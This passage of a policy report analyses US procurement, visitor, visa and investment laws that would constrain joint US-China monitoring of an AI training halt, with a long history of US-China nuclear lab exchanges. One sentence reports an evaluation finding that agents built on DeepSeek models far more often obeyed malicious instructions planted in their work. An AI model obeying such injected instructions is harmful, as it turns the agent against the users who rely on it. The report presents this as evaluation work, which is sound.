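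Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not award a contract to a listed company or a company it controls. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a memorandum to its contracting officers, exempts components, intelligence activities and contracts from before that date. It also defines a Chinese military company more broadly than section 1260H does, by including Chinese organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Its exception for testing applies only to an older ban on buying weapons and other military goods from such companies. The Pentagon can waive the bans. From 30 June 2027, it also may not buy listed companies' finished goods through other suppliers.

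American contractors may still use equipment from listed companies in their own buildings, unless section 889 covers it. But the Pentagon cannot award them a contract if they employ a lobbying firm that also works for a listed company.

Two federal courts limited the list's effects in the summer of 2026. On 5 July, a judge in California temporarily stopped the Pentagon from applying the lobbying rule to Alibaba, which remains listed as a Chinese military company for all other purposes. On 7 August, a judge in Washington blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company. The court found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The ruling is preliminary, but it suggests that a Chinese manufacturer of monitoring equipment could get its listing suspended if the Pentagon had little evidence for it.

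### DeepSeek and the Pentagon

Section 1532 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 gave the Pentagon until 17 January 2026 to remove certain AI from its systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) both describe a ban on AI from China and three other countries, which makes the ban sound much wider than it is.

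AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the enacted text, which requires a ban only on AI from DeepSeek, the hedge fund High Flyer (which owns DeepSeek), and other companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports. For all other Chinese AI, the Secretary of Defense only had to consider a ban. The law firm Freshfields also reads the section as aimed mainly at this group of companies.

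Contractors may not use DeepSeek's models to perform a Pentagon contract, but may use them in other work. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, for testing and evaluation that national security requires, for operations such as counterintelligence, or for mission-critical functions. Section 6604 of the same act gives the intelligence agencies a similar instruction.

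### Devices that both sides could trust

The inspecting country fears that the host has rigged a monitor to report false readings, and the host fears that the monitor secretly collects or transmits more than the agreement allows. Nuclear arms control has the same difficulty. In the late 1990s, specialists from the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed devices that could confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the warhead's design. The devices measured radiation and displayed only a pass or a fail. The specialists found it hard to convince inspectors that the result was genuine and to convince the host that the devices revealed nothing else.

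One response is to design the device jointly. British and Norwegian engineers developed a measuring device together as part of an exercise on warhead dismantlement that began in 2007. If American and Chinese engineers agreed on every circuit and line of code, neither side would have to trust a design made by the other. They would still need a way to check that the finished device matched the agreed design. Sending an unpublished design to China might also require an export licence.

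The two countries could also build the device together, with both teams watching the assembly and sealing the case. Or each could build its own and attach both to the same cable or power line. If the readings differed, inspectors would know that one device was faulty or rigged. Using two devices would make it harder to fake a reading, but the host would still have to check that the visitors' device was not being used to spy.

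Random sampling helps inspectors check finished devices. Suppose a factory delivers 100 monitors and inspectors choose 20 to take apart. If the factory has tampered with ten of the 100, the inspectors have about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If it has tampered with only one, the chance is 20 per cent. The two sides could then assign the remaining monitors to sites by drawing lots, so that the factory could not send a doctored one to the most important site.

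Sampling works only if experts can recognise tampering, which is difficult in a chip with billions of transistors. The FAR Council similarly defends section 5949 by arguing that hidden functions become much harder to find once a chip is inside a product. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser avoided most of this problem in 2019 by building a warhead verification device around a 1970s processor. The chip was simple enough to examine, and its makers could hardly have planned to cheat on a treaty decades later. A chip that old could run a power meter, but it is far too slow to process a data centre's traffic.

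A government can also protect itself by refusing chips from the other side, as the US does under section 5949. In May 2023, China similarly barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the American memory company Micron. If both governments insisted on such rules for monitoring equipment, they would need chips from third countries. Sections 889 and 5949 would allow chips from Taiwanese, South Korean or European manufacturers, but China might worry about American influence over those companies.

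### A monitor with Chinese chips in a contractor's data centre

Suppose that in 2028 an American company trains its own models in one hall of a data centre and rents computers in another hall to a civilian federal agency. A halt agreement requires monitoring devices in both halls. Each of the devices below contains chips from SMIC.

| Monitoring device | Hall for the company's own training | Hall that serves the agency |
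|---|---|---|
| Network gateway from a non-Chinese manufacturer | Neither section applies | Section 5949 probably applies |
| Network gateway from Huawei | Section 889 applies | Section 889 applies, and probably section 5949 |
| Power meter from Huawei that cannot route or read data | Neither section applies | Section 5949 might apply |
| Camera from Hikvision | Section 889 probably applies | Section 889 probably applies, and section 5949 might |

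Section 889 does not cover the first gateway because SMIC is not one of the companies the section names. Section 5949 also allows the gateway in the training hall, where the company only uses it and sells nothing to the government. In the other hall, the agency's data would pass through the gateway, so the agency would probably be buying a service that included a covered chip. A power meter on the wall is less clearly part of that service.

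The Huawei gateway would put all the company's federal contracts at risk, even if it never touched the agency's data. It could not qualify for the exemption for equipment that neither routes nor reads traffic, because it has to read and alter the messages that pass through it. The Huawei meter does qualify, if it counts as telecommunications equipment at all. The camera's status depends on whether checking a treaty is a national security purpose, which would be hard to deny.

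The company might reply that it does not "use" a monitor that foreign inspectors own and operate. The FAR Council's June proposal would help a little, since it lists some activities that do not count as use, including maintenance and testing services, but hosting an inspector's equipment is not on the list. A company with billions of dollars in federal contracts would want a written answer from the government before it let anyone connect the device.

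Ownership also matters under section 5949. If the Coalition Technical Body in MIRI's draft bought the monitors, no federal agency would be purchasing them. But if China donated them to an American agency, the agency might still break the law by accepting them, because the section forbids agencies to "procure or obtain" covered products. The agency could keep monitors that were already part of its service before 23 December 2027.

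The Director of National Intelligence could waive section 889 for the Huawei gateway, and any of the five officials with a national security waiver could waive section 5949 for the chips. An ordinary agency head would find it harder to waive section 5949, because the agency could probably buy a monitor without Chinese chips, even though China would not trust it. The simplest solution is to keep Huawei and Hikvision out of the design and use Chinese chips only where China insists on them.

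### Testing a Chinese model for dangerous abilities

The US government already tests Chinese models. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published results for three DeepSeek models. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the models on its own servers, so it did not have to buy anything from DeepSeek or send it any data. The DeepSeek models did worse than the best American model on hacking tasks. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents based on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

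Section 1532 does not prevent this work, because it binds only the Pentagon and its contractors. A Pentagon laboratory would need a waiver to repeat the DeepSeek tests, and the waiver for testing and evaluation covers such work. The laboratory could test Moonshot's model without a waiver unless the Secretary had extended the ban to other Chinese AI.

Outside contractors could face a different rule. In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that would require AI suppliers to use only "American AI Systems". GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines these as systems developed and produced in the United States. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft might exclude DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Read literally, the clause could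 stop a company from running those models even when the government had hired it to test them, so the final version would need an exception for evaluation.

Testing is harder when a Chinese company keeps its model weights private, because the tester has to use the company's own servers. The Pentagon would need a waiver to sign a contract with Alibaba for such access, unless the contract was for an intelligence activity. CAISI could sign such a contract now without a waiver, but from December 2027 it would need one if the service ran on chips from SMIC or one of the two memory manufacturers.

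## Limits on Chinese visitors, inspectors and military contacts

People would have to install and check the monitoring equipment and question the staff who worked near it, even if both governments trusted the equipment. Under MIRI's draft treaty, Chinese officials would do much of this work in the United States. Federal law restricts whom the nuclear weapons laboratories may admit, what American officers may show the Chinese military, and which technical visitors can get a visa. Congress wrote the first version of the laboratory and military limits in 1999, after a House committee accused China of stealing warhead designs. In the previous few years, American weapons laboratories had worked with Chinese weapons scientists on ways to verify arms control, and that programme is the closest precedent for joint verification of a halt.

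### What the weapons laboratories did together

Weapons scientists from the two countries had met informally since about 1980. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with close ties to China's bomb programme, arranged many of the visits. One guest, former Los Alamos National Laboratory director Harold Agnew, walked through the tunnels at China's Lop Nur test site and took rock samples home for analysis. What American visitors learned about the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of China's weapons more precisely, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*. Five more Americans visited Lop Nur in June 1990. Three of them were associated with American intelligence analysis, as Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*.

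Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, wanted a broad programme of joint science with China, like the one the American laboratories had begun with Russia. The State Department approved only exchanges on arms control and nonproliferation. In July 1994 it asked the Energy Department to set these up between the three American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and their Chinese counterparts. Officials from six agencies supervised the work, and each country paid its own costs. At its peak the programme paid for about two full-time scientists at each American laboratory.

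The main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs the country's nuclear weapons. Prindle (1998), who managed the China work at Sandia, describes the projects from the lab's perspective in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. From June 1997, scientists compared computer models that trace radioactive material in the air back to its source, which can help detect a secret nuclear test. That August, Americans explained in Beijing how weapons scientists help their government decide which exports to control. Eighteen CAEP scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, in Sichuan, to attend.

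The largest project was a demonstration in July 1998 of how to guard and keep track of nuclear material, held in a vault-like room at a civilian institute near Beijing. China provided the room, real nuclear material and the instruments that measured it. The United States provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Scientists from both countries worked together on the technical specifications and wrote a bilingual handbook.

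The Chinese institutes turned down a joint study that would have helped analysts tell the seismic signals of mine blasts from those of nuclear tests. CAEP considered the study outside its field. The institute that had run China's tests feared the data would help Americans work out how powerful those tests had been. For a similar reason, a data centre owner might object to sharing old power readings.

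By late 1998 the two sides planned to rehearse an on-site inspection as a table-top exercise and to discuss how to verify a ban on making bomb material, but the programme ended before they could do either.

### The Cox Committee and the end of the programme

In June 1998 the House set up a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate American satellite launches on Chinese rockets. Representative John Spratt, a member of the committee, explained in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that several launches had failed and that technology had passed to China during the accident investigations without a State Department licence. The committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories in October and finished a classified report on 3 January 1999. A public version followed in May.

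The report's chapter on the laboratories, *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information*, alleges that China stole classified information on seven American warheads, including the most advanced, the W-88, which submarines carry. Much of the evidence came from a Chinese document that an informant gave the CIA in 1995. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, but its analysts still judged that the document contained American design information.

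The committee also argued that the exchanges themselves helped China to spy. It said that Chinese scientists would reveal that they already knew something about American designs in order to draw out more, and that visits to the laboratories helped China identify people to recruit. The public chapter describes one leak during an exchange between laboratories. Chinese hosts pressed an American lecturer to solve a problem related to nuclear weapons. The lecturer knew that the answer was classified but offered an analogy instead of refusing, and saw at once that the hosts had understood it. The chapter gives no date, so the incident may have happened before 1994. The committee put its other examples in the classified report.

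The best-documented leaks in the chapter happened outside the programme. Peter Lee, an American physicist, admitted that he gave Chinese weapons scientists classified information about laser fusion in 1985 and about detecting submarines in 1997. The first disclosure came nine years before the programme began, and by the second Lee was working for a private contractor.

A Lawrence Livermore report, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), objected that the Cox committee had made the exchanges sound uncontrolled. The laboratories kept Chinese visitors out of the fenced areas where staff did classified work, except for courtesy calls at the director's office. Security officers checked the visitors' backgrounds and questioned American travellers when they returned. American delegations in China brought their own interpreters and stayed together.

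China formally ended the programme. In February 1999 the institute that handled test-ban verification told the Americans that joint work would have to wait. China's chief arms control diplomat, Sha Zukang, cancelled a visit to Sandia because he feared that a Chinese official's presence at an American weapons laboratory would inflame feelings further. In March the US government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom investigators suspected of spying. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. China broke off contact with all the Energy Department's laboratories for the next few years, while US agencies and members of Congress discouraged contact from the American side.

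Five years later, a disagreement over one word blocked the restart of the exchange between the weapons laboratories. The Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Hecker learned that the allegations had humiliated China's weapons scientists, whose friends and relatives even came to believe that they had copied American designs. Cooperation did resume with China's civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for instance, it improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material.

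### What the exchange was worth

No one has published a full comparison of the programme's benefits and leaks. According to the Arms Control Association, the Cox Committee acknowledged that the government had never definitively assessed the exchanges, and recommended that agencies examine the risks by July 1999. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who had long worked with Chinese colleagues, complained in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had counted the losses without weighing them against the gains.

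A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the director of the CIA. It agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and had probably used it to speed up its own work. According to Hecker, the panel thought China was more likely to have used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also saw potential value in contacts between the laboratories and wanted a separate study of them. Its findings support the committee's claim that China spied, but they do not show that China obtained the information through the arms control programme.

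Hecker strongly defends the programme, though as its founder he has an obvious interest in doing so. He points out that it gave Americans a rare view of China's weapons laboratories. The American embassy described the export control workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry. Hecker found little or no nuclear security at a civilian institute near Beijing in 1994, and saw it improve greatly over some 40 later visits. But China also worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in those years, and Hecker is unsure how much of the improvement reached the military sites.

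Hecker's account also gives a good reason for caution. He believes that China wanted to learn how American laboratories train people, run experiments and test computer codes more than it wanted particular secrets. CAEP later rebuilt itself along similar lines. Guards and classification rules can't stop visitors from learning these methods. Under a halt agreement, this would matter less if inspectors mainly saw meters and sealed machines than if they spent months designing monitors with American engineers.

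Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reported that the physicist Hui Zhang had proposed resuming the exchanges with less sensitive work. Congress has since made exchange visits to the weapons laboratories harder.

### Contacts with the Chinese military

Congress passed the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999) about four months after the public Cox Report. Its section 1201 forbids the Secretary of Defense to authorise a contact between the American armed forces and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) if "inappropriate exposure" to any of 12 subjects would create a national security risk:

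- force projection
- nuclear operations
- advanced combined-arms and joint combat
- advanced logistics
- chemical and biological defence, and other capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction
- surveillance and reconnaissance
- joint warfighting experiments and other work on transforming warfare
- military space operations
- other advanced capabilities of the armed forces
- arms sales and transfers of military technology
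- the release of classified or restricted information
- access to a Defense Department laboratory

The section does not forbid all discussion of these subjects. The Secretary has to judge whether the exposure is inappropriate and whether it creates a risk, and that discretion is wide enough to block nearly any technical exchange or to allow a good deal. The section exempts search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations and has no expiry date.

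Supporters of the law thought the Clinton administration had shown Chinese officers too much, including warships, exercises and manuals, as the Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China* argued. Zhou (2015), an honorary fellow at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, wrote that nothing else had done as much lasting damage to military relations as the law. Contacts continued, and in January 2000 Defense Secretary William Cohen met a senior Chinese general, a meeting that USC's *Exchange Database* records as the law's first test. Members of Congress later asked whether the Pentagon was complying with the law and whether the meetings were worth having, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2010).

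Under a halt agreement, section 1201 would matter mainly at military sites. American officers could explain to Chinese officers why a human must approve certain decisions, which would be a natural follow-up to the Shenzhen understanding. If the Americans demonstrated an AI system that helps choose targets, they would expose the PLA to an advanced capability, and the Secretary would have to find that the exposure was appropriate. The section does not apply to a Chinese civilian official who visits a company. The status of CAEP's experts is less clear, because the academy has reported to the PLA.

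### The bar on entering weapons laboratories

The same act of 1999 required background reviews before citizens of sensitive countries entered the weapons laboratories. The NDAA for fiscal year 2025 added a ban on citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. ExchangeMonitor's *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (2024) reported that the Biden administration had objected to an earlier House version because the laboratories already screened their visitors. Ambrose (2024), of the American Institute of Physics, noted that the final version would apply to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia from 15 April 2025.

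The current text, 10 U.S.C. § 6222, covers facilities that directly support the mission of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. The facility must be at a weapons laboratory, a weapons factory or a site that supports nuclear propulsion for the Navy. Visitors from the four countries may enter only the parts open to the public. The bar applies whether or not the work in the room is classified.

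For the weapons laboratories, the next year's defence act mostly moved the existing bar from one part of the U.S. Code to another, although The Washington Times (2025) reported the act's restrictions as new. The notes to the new section record only changes to headings and margins.

The Secretary of Energy can waive the bar for an individual by certifying four things to Congress at least 30 days before the visit:

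- The visit serves US national security interests.
- The visitor will see no classified or restricted data.
- The department has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks.
- The background review found no "previously unreported" link to the military or intelligence services of any of the four countries.

The last condition allows a visitor whose military link is already known. Congress does not have to approve the waiver. The notice period rules out MIRI's 24-hour challenge inspections unless the inspectors are cleared beforehand. The department could perhaps certify a standing list of inspectors for particular sites, since the text does not require a fixed date for each visit.

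Two exemptions concern verification. The bar does not limit the Secretary's power to admit people involved in IAEA inspections, or people involved in "information exchanges" that support American work on nonproliferation, counterproliferation or counterterrorism under a treaty or another legally binding agreement. Lawyers could argue that a halt treaty is about nonproliferation, because it would keep dangerous AI from spreading. But Congress wrote "inspection" for the IAEA and "information exchanges" for other agreements, which suggests that the second exemption may not cover a Chinese inspection team. A political understanding such as the one in Shenzhen would not qualify, because it is not legally binding.

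### Visas for technical visitors

Every Chinese inspector would also need permission to enter the United States. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars anyone who a consular officer reasonably believes is coming to break or evade export law, even if that is incidental to the trip. Consular officers can send applications that involve sensitive technology to Washington for a security review called Visas Mantis. If the Commerce Department had already licensed the technology an inspector would see, showing it to that inspector would not break export law. The Department of Homeland Security can also waive this bar for a temporary visitor if the State Department recommends it.

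In May 2020 Trump issued a proclamation suspending entry for many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. The proclamation covers student and exchange visas, so it would not apply to a government inspector on an official visa, but it could keep out a Chinese researcher whom an American university invited to help design a monitor. The President can withdraw the proclamation without Congress.

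An American company that hired a Chinese engineer to work on a monitor would usually have to state in the visa petition whether the job required an export licence. Because visa reviews take time, inspectors for short-notice visits would need to live in the United States or hold multiple-entry visas.

### A commercial AI data centre

No general federal law prevents a Chinese government inspector from visiting, by invitation, a data centre where a company that does no classified work trains its models. Neither section 1201 nor the laboratory bar applies. With a valid visa, the inspector could walk through the halls, count the server racks, read serial numbers on the outside of machines and look at a power meter. Staff could answer questions about when a training run began and how many chips it used, but they might need an export licence to explain unpublished details of the chips.

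It is a crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction without first notifying the Attorney General. The law exempts accredited diplomats and officials whom a foreign government openly acknowledges and sponsors. That exemption should cover an inspector whom both governments had named publicly, but it would not cover a private engineer whom Beijing had quietly asked to look around.

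The owner's consent makes the entry lawful and lets the company disclose its own business secrets. It does not replace a visa or an export licence, or release the company from promises to others. For example, Nvidia may have supplied technical documents in confidence, and customers who rent machines in the same building may have contracts that bar outsiders from their data. If NASA used part of the site, the ban on hosting official Chinese visitors could also apply.

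Consent is also a weak basis for verification, because the company can choose which halls to show, ask the inspector to leave, or refuse the next visit. A company secretly training a forbidden model would have a strong reason to refuse, and a Chinese inspector currently has no right to insist on access.

### A supercomputer at a national laboratory

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, has more than 40,000 AMD processors that can run AI models, so MIRI's draft would require the United States to declare it. The NNSA uses it mainly for classified simulations of nuclear weapons. A Chinese inspector could visit the laboratory's public areas and read what it publishes about the machine, but could not enter the computer hall without a waiver from the Secretary of Energy or a treaty that clearly met one of the exemptions.

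A waiver might allow a short, escorted visit to count cabinets while the screens were off. It could not cover a check of El Capitan's programs, because the Secretary would have to certify that the visitor would see no classified or restricted data. Power readings might also be a problem if they revealed the timing or size of weapons calculations. Automated monitoring would reduce the number of visits, but someone would still have to install the monitors. The laboratory's own staff could install them while Chinese inspectors watched by video, as long as the video showed nothing classified or export-controlled.

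The US government owns the laboratory and a contractor runs it, so the laboratory's director cannot admit a barred visitor by agreeing to the inspection. The Energy Department can agree to it only through the waiver or an exemption.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which houses the Frontier supercomputer, is mainly a civilian science laboratory and not one of the three weapons laboratories, so the statutory bar does not ordinarily cover its computer hall. The Energy Department's own rules on foreign visitors apply there instead, and the department can change them without a certification under this statute. Oak Ridge would therefore be an easier place than Livermore for a first trial inspection.

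## Outbound investment rules and the CHIPS Act limits on joint research

A first trial inspection might need a few dozen monitors. A full halt agreement would need them at every large data centre in both countries, so chip companies would have to make the parts in quantity. Each government might trust a part more if one of its own companies had helped to develop it, which would require American and Chinese companies to work together. Two sets of rules restrict such partnerships. The Treasury Department limits American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, chips and a few other technologies. Chip makers that took factory subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also face Commerce Department limits on what they may do in China or with Chinese partners.

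### From an executive order to a statute

President Biden started the outbound investment programme on 9 August 2023 with Executive Order 14105. Export law already controlled the sale of sensitive technology, but an American fund could still buy a share of a Chinese chip designer and help it grow. In *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, the regulation that carries out the order, the Treasury argues that American investors bring prestige, management help and access to talent and further finance, as well as money. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) quotes Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, as saying that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can".

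The order covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Biden based it on a declared national emergency, which a President must renew every year. The Treasury's detailed rule took effect on 2 January 2025. At that point a President could still have ended the programme by revoking the order.

Congress changed this on 18 December 2025, when the COINS Act became law. Steptoe's *COINS Act codifies and expands outbound investment rules* explains that Congress wanted to give the programme its own statutory basis, although the act leaves many details to the Treasury. The Treasury must issue new regulations within 450 days, by 13 March 2027, and the existing rule applies until then. The act's provisions last seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), so they will expire around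 the end of 2032 unless Congress extends them.

### How the current rule sorts a transaction

Investors apply the rule to each deal themselves, and then drop the deal, report it or find that an exception covers it. The Treasury does not review deals individually in advance.

The first question under the outbound investment rules is whether a US person is involved. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone in the United States. An American parent company must also report certain deals by foreign companies it controls, and take all reasonable steps to stop them from making prohibited ones.

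The rule applies only if the other party is a "covered foreign person". This is usually someone who engages in an activity that the rule covers and is a Chinese citizen, the Chinese government, a company organised or based in China, or a company at least half owned by any of these. Some holding companies also count if they get most of their revenue or profit from such businesses.

The deal must also be of a covered type, such as buying shares, making a loan that can turn into shares, building or expanding a business in China, entering a joint venture or making some investments in foreign funds. Investors are responsible for what they know and for what they would have learned from a "reasonable and diligent inquiry."

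The Chinese company's activity then determines whether the deal is prohibited or only notifiable. For AI, the outcome under the rule depends on both a system's purpose and the number of operations used to train it. Pillsbury's *Prohibited and notifiable transactions* sets out the conditions for a ban, which appear below with those for notification.

| | Prohibited | Notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations |
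| Purpose | Only for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or the developer intends such a use | Designed with such a use among others, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or the control of robots |

DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which alone would make an investment in DeepSeek notifiable but not prohibited. MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run of that size.

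For chips, the rule prohibits investment in companies that design advanced AI chips, make processors of about the 14-nanometre generation or newer, or use advanced packaging. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New restrictions on investments in China to be imposed Jan 2* notes that investors must report other investments in chip design, fabrication or packaging to the US government. These investments are also prohibited if the Chinese company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List or certain other government lists.

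Investors who must notify the Treasury have 30 days after completing the deal to do so. The exceptions cover publicly traded shares, fund investments of up to $2 million, some transactions between an American parent and its foreign subsidiaries, and shares that employees receive as pay. The Treasury Secretary can also exempt a deal that is in the national interest.

After the last adjustment in January 2025, the maximum civil penalty was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. A wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also void a prohibited deal or force the investor to sell.

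The first penalty under the outbound investment rule was for failing to report a small investment that the rule would have allowed. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, put about $92,000 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not tell the Treasury. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) reports that the Treasury fined Amidi $200,000 in July 2026 and made the case public in October.

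### What the COINS Act and the October proposal change

The COINS Act extends the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. It also covers Venezuela, but only while the Maduro regime is in power, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). The sectors it adds are high-performance computing, supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

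The act may also cover companies that are less than half Chinese-owned, if a Chinese company or a member of the Communist Party directs or controls them. A separate part of the act authorises sanctions on certain companies with ties to China. Sanctions could block all kinds of business with a company, so they would be a much more serious problem for a joint verification project than a limit on investment. The Treasury may publish a database of covered companies, which would make them easier for investors to identify.

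On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed regulations to carry out the act, and it is taking comments until 7 December. *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) says that the Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. The new rules will not be retroactive, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

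WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the proposal would ban investment in any Chinese company that develops a "super intelligence system". Here too, "super intelligence" just means AI. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because AI is advancing too fast for one benchmark to identify the advanced models. The new definition covers anything that runs on a model, including software agents, drones and industrial robots. Under the proposal, Amidi's fund could not have invested in Noematrix.

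Rhodium Group links the wider test of who counts as Chinese to Manus AI, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore. The Treasury had trouble justifying a review of an American venture capital firm's investment in Manus. The proposal would cover any company whose main business activities are in China, even if its formal headquarters are elsewhere, and any company whose management a Chinese person can direct by contract.

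The Treasury also wants to add biotechnology and to prohibit any notifiable deal with a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Investments of $50,000 or less and purchases of publicly traded shares would be exempt.

American business groups have warned that foreign companies could take the market share American firms give up in China. Enforcement may also be weak. Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but the Treasury has asked for less than $10 million and seven new staff, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The programme will probably depend mostly on investors' own lawyers, who tend to advise against deals that might break the rules.

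### The conditions on CHIPS Act money

The CHIPS Act provided $39 billion to subsidise chip manufacturing in the United States. Intel, Micron, Texas Instruments, GlobalFoundries, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung won awards. Nvidia and AMD, which design most American AI chips but own no factories, received none. Congress attached two conditions to stop recipients from using the subsidy to free up money for factories in China, or from passing on what they learned.

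For ten years after the award, a recipient may not make a significant investment that materially expands chip manufacturing in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Under the Commerce Department's rule of September 2023, a material expansion means a new factory, or extra space or production lines that raise an existing factory's capacity by more than 5 per cent. Companies have more freedom with "legacy" chips, which for processors means the 28-nanometre generation or older. They may enlarge an existing legacy factory by up to 10 per cent, and may build a new one if at least 85 per cent of its output goes into products used in the host country.

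Under the other condition, Commerce must recover the full award if the recipient "knowingly engages in any joint research or technology licensing effort" with a foreign entity of concern on a technology that raises national security concerns. Commerce must tell the recipient which technologies these are before the work starts.

A foreign entity of concern includes any company organised under Chinese law or based mainly in China, and organisations on several US government lists, such as the Entity List. Joint research means research and development that two or more parties do together, including through a joint venture. Technology licensing means making trade secrets or know-how available to another party by contract. The sensitive technologies are chips that Commerce defines as critical to national security, such as those for quantum computers or high-radiation environments, and electronics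 that the export rules control for national security or regional stability.

Commerce's definition of joint research leaves out some activities that chip companies need in ordinary business. A recipient may work with Chinese companies on international standards, license patents to them, and share what outside factories need to make or package its chips. The definition also leaves out research within the recipient's own corporate group.

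The conditions apply only to companies that accepted CHIPS Act funding. A separate tax credit for chip factories has a similar limit on expansion in China but none on joint research. The government can renegotiate some of the terms. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, and Intel announced that the deal would remove the claw-back provisions on the $2.2 billion it had already received. However, the statute itself requires repayment for prohibited joint research, so the Commerce Department may not be able to waive that condition by contract.

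### A joint venture for tamper-evident chips

Suppose GlobalFoundries, which has a CHIPS award of up to $1.5 billion, and a private Chinese chip designer set up a 50-50 joint venture in Shanghai to develop a tamper-evident chip for monitoring devices. The chip shows inspectors if anyone has opened or altered it. It also signs each reading with a secret key, so inspectors can check that nobody has changed the reading. The partners choose a 28-nanometre process, which is old enough to be cheap and easier to examine than a newer one. The Chinese designer is not on any US government list.

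Under the current Treasury rule, GlobalFoundries is a US person and a joint venture is a covered type of deal, wherever the venture is located. The new company will design chips, which is a covered activity. The Chinese partner becomes a covered foreign person by joining the venture, even if it has never designed a chip. Because the chips are neither AI chips nor especially advanced, the deal is notifiable, which means it can go ahead but GlobalFoundries has to file a form within 30 days after closing.

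Small changes would make the deal illegal. If the partners put the security features inside an advanced AI chip, as some verification methods require, the venture would be designing a prohibited product. The Treasury rule would also prohibit the venture if the partner were Huawei, because Huawei is on the Entity List. The October proposal would extend the prohibition to a venture with Alibaba, because the Pentagon lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company.

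The proposal could also stop ventures that make other monitoring equipment. According to Rhodium Group, it would prohibit investment in optical components for AI data centres. The network gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose uses a splitter in the optical fibre, and the final technical definitions would determine whether such a simple component is covered. If a power meter used a small trained model to recognise suspicious patterns, it might count as a "super intelligence system", and an American company could not then invest in a Chinese firm that developed it.

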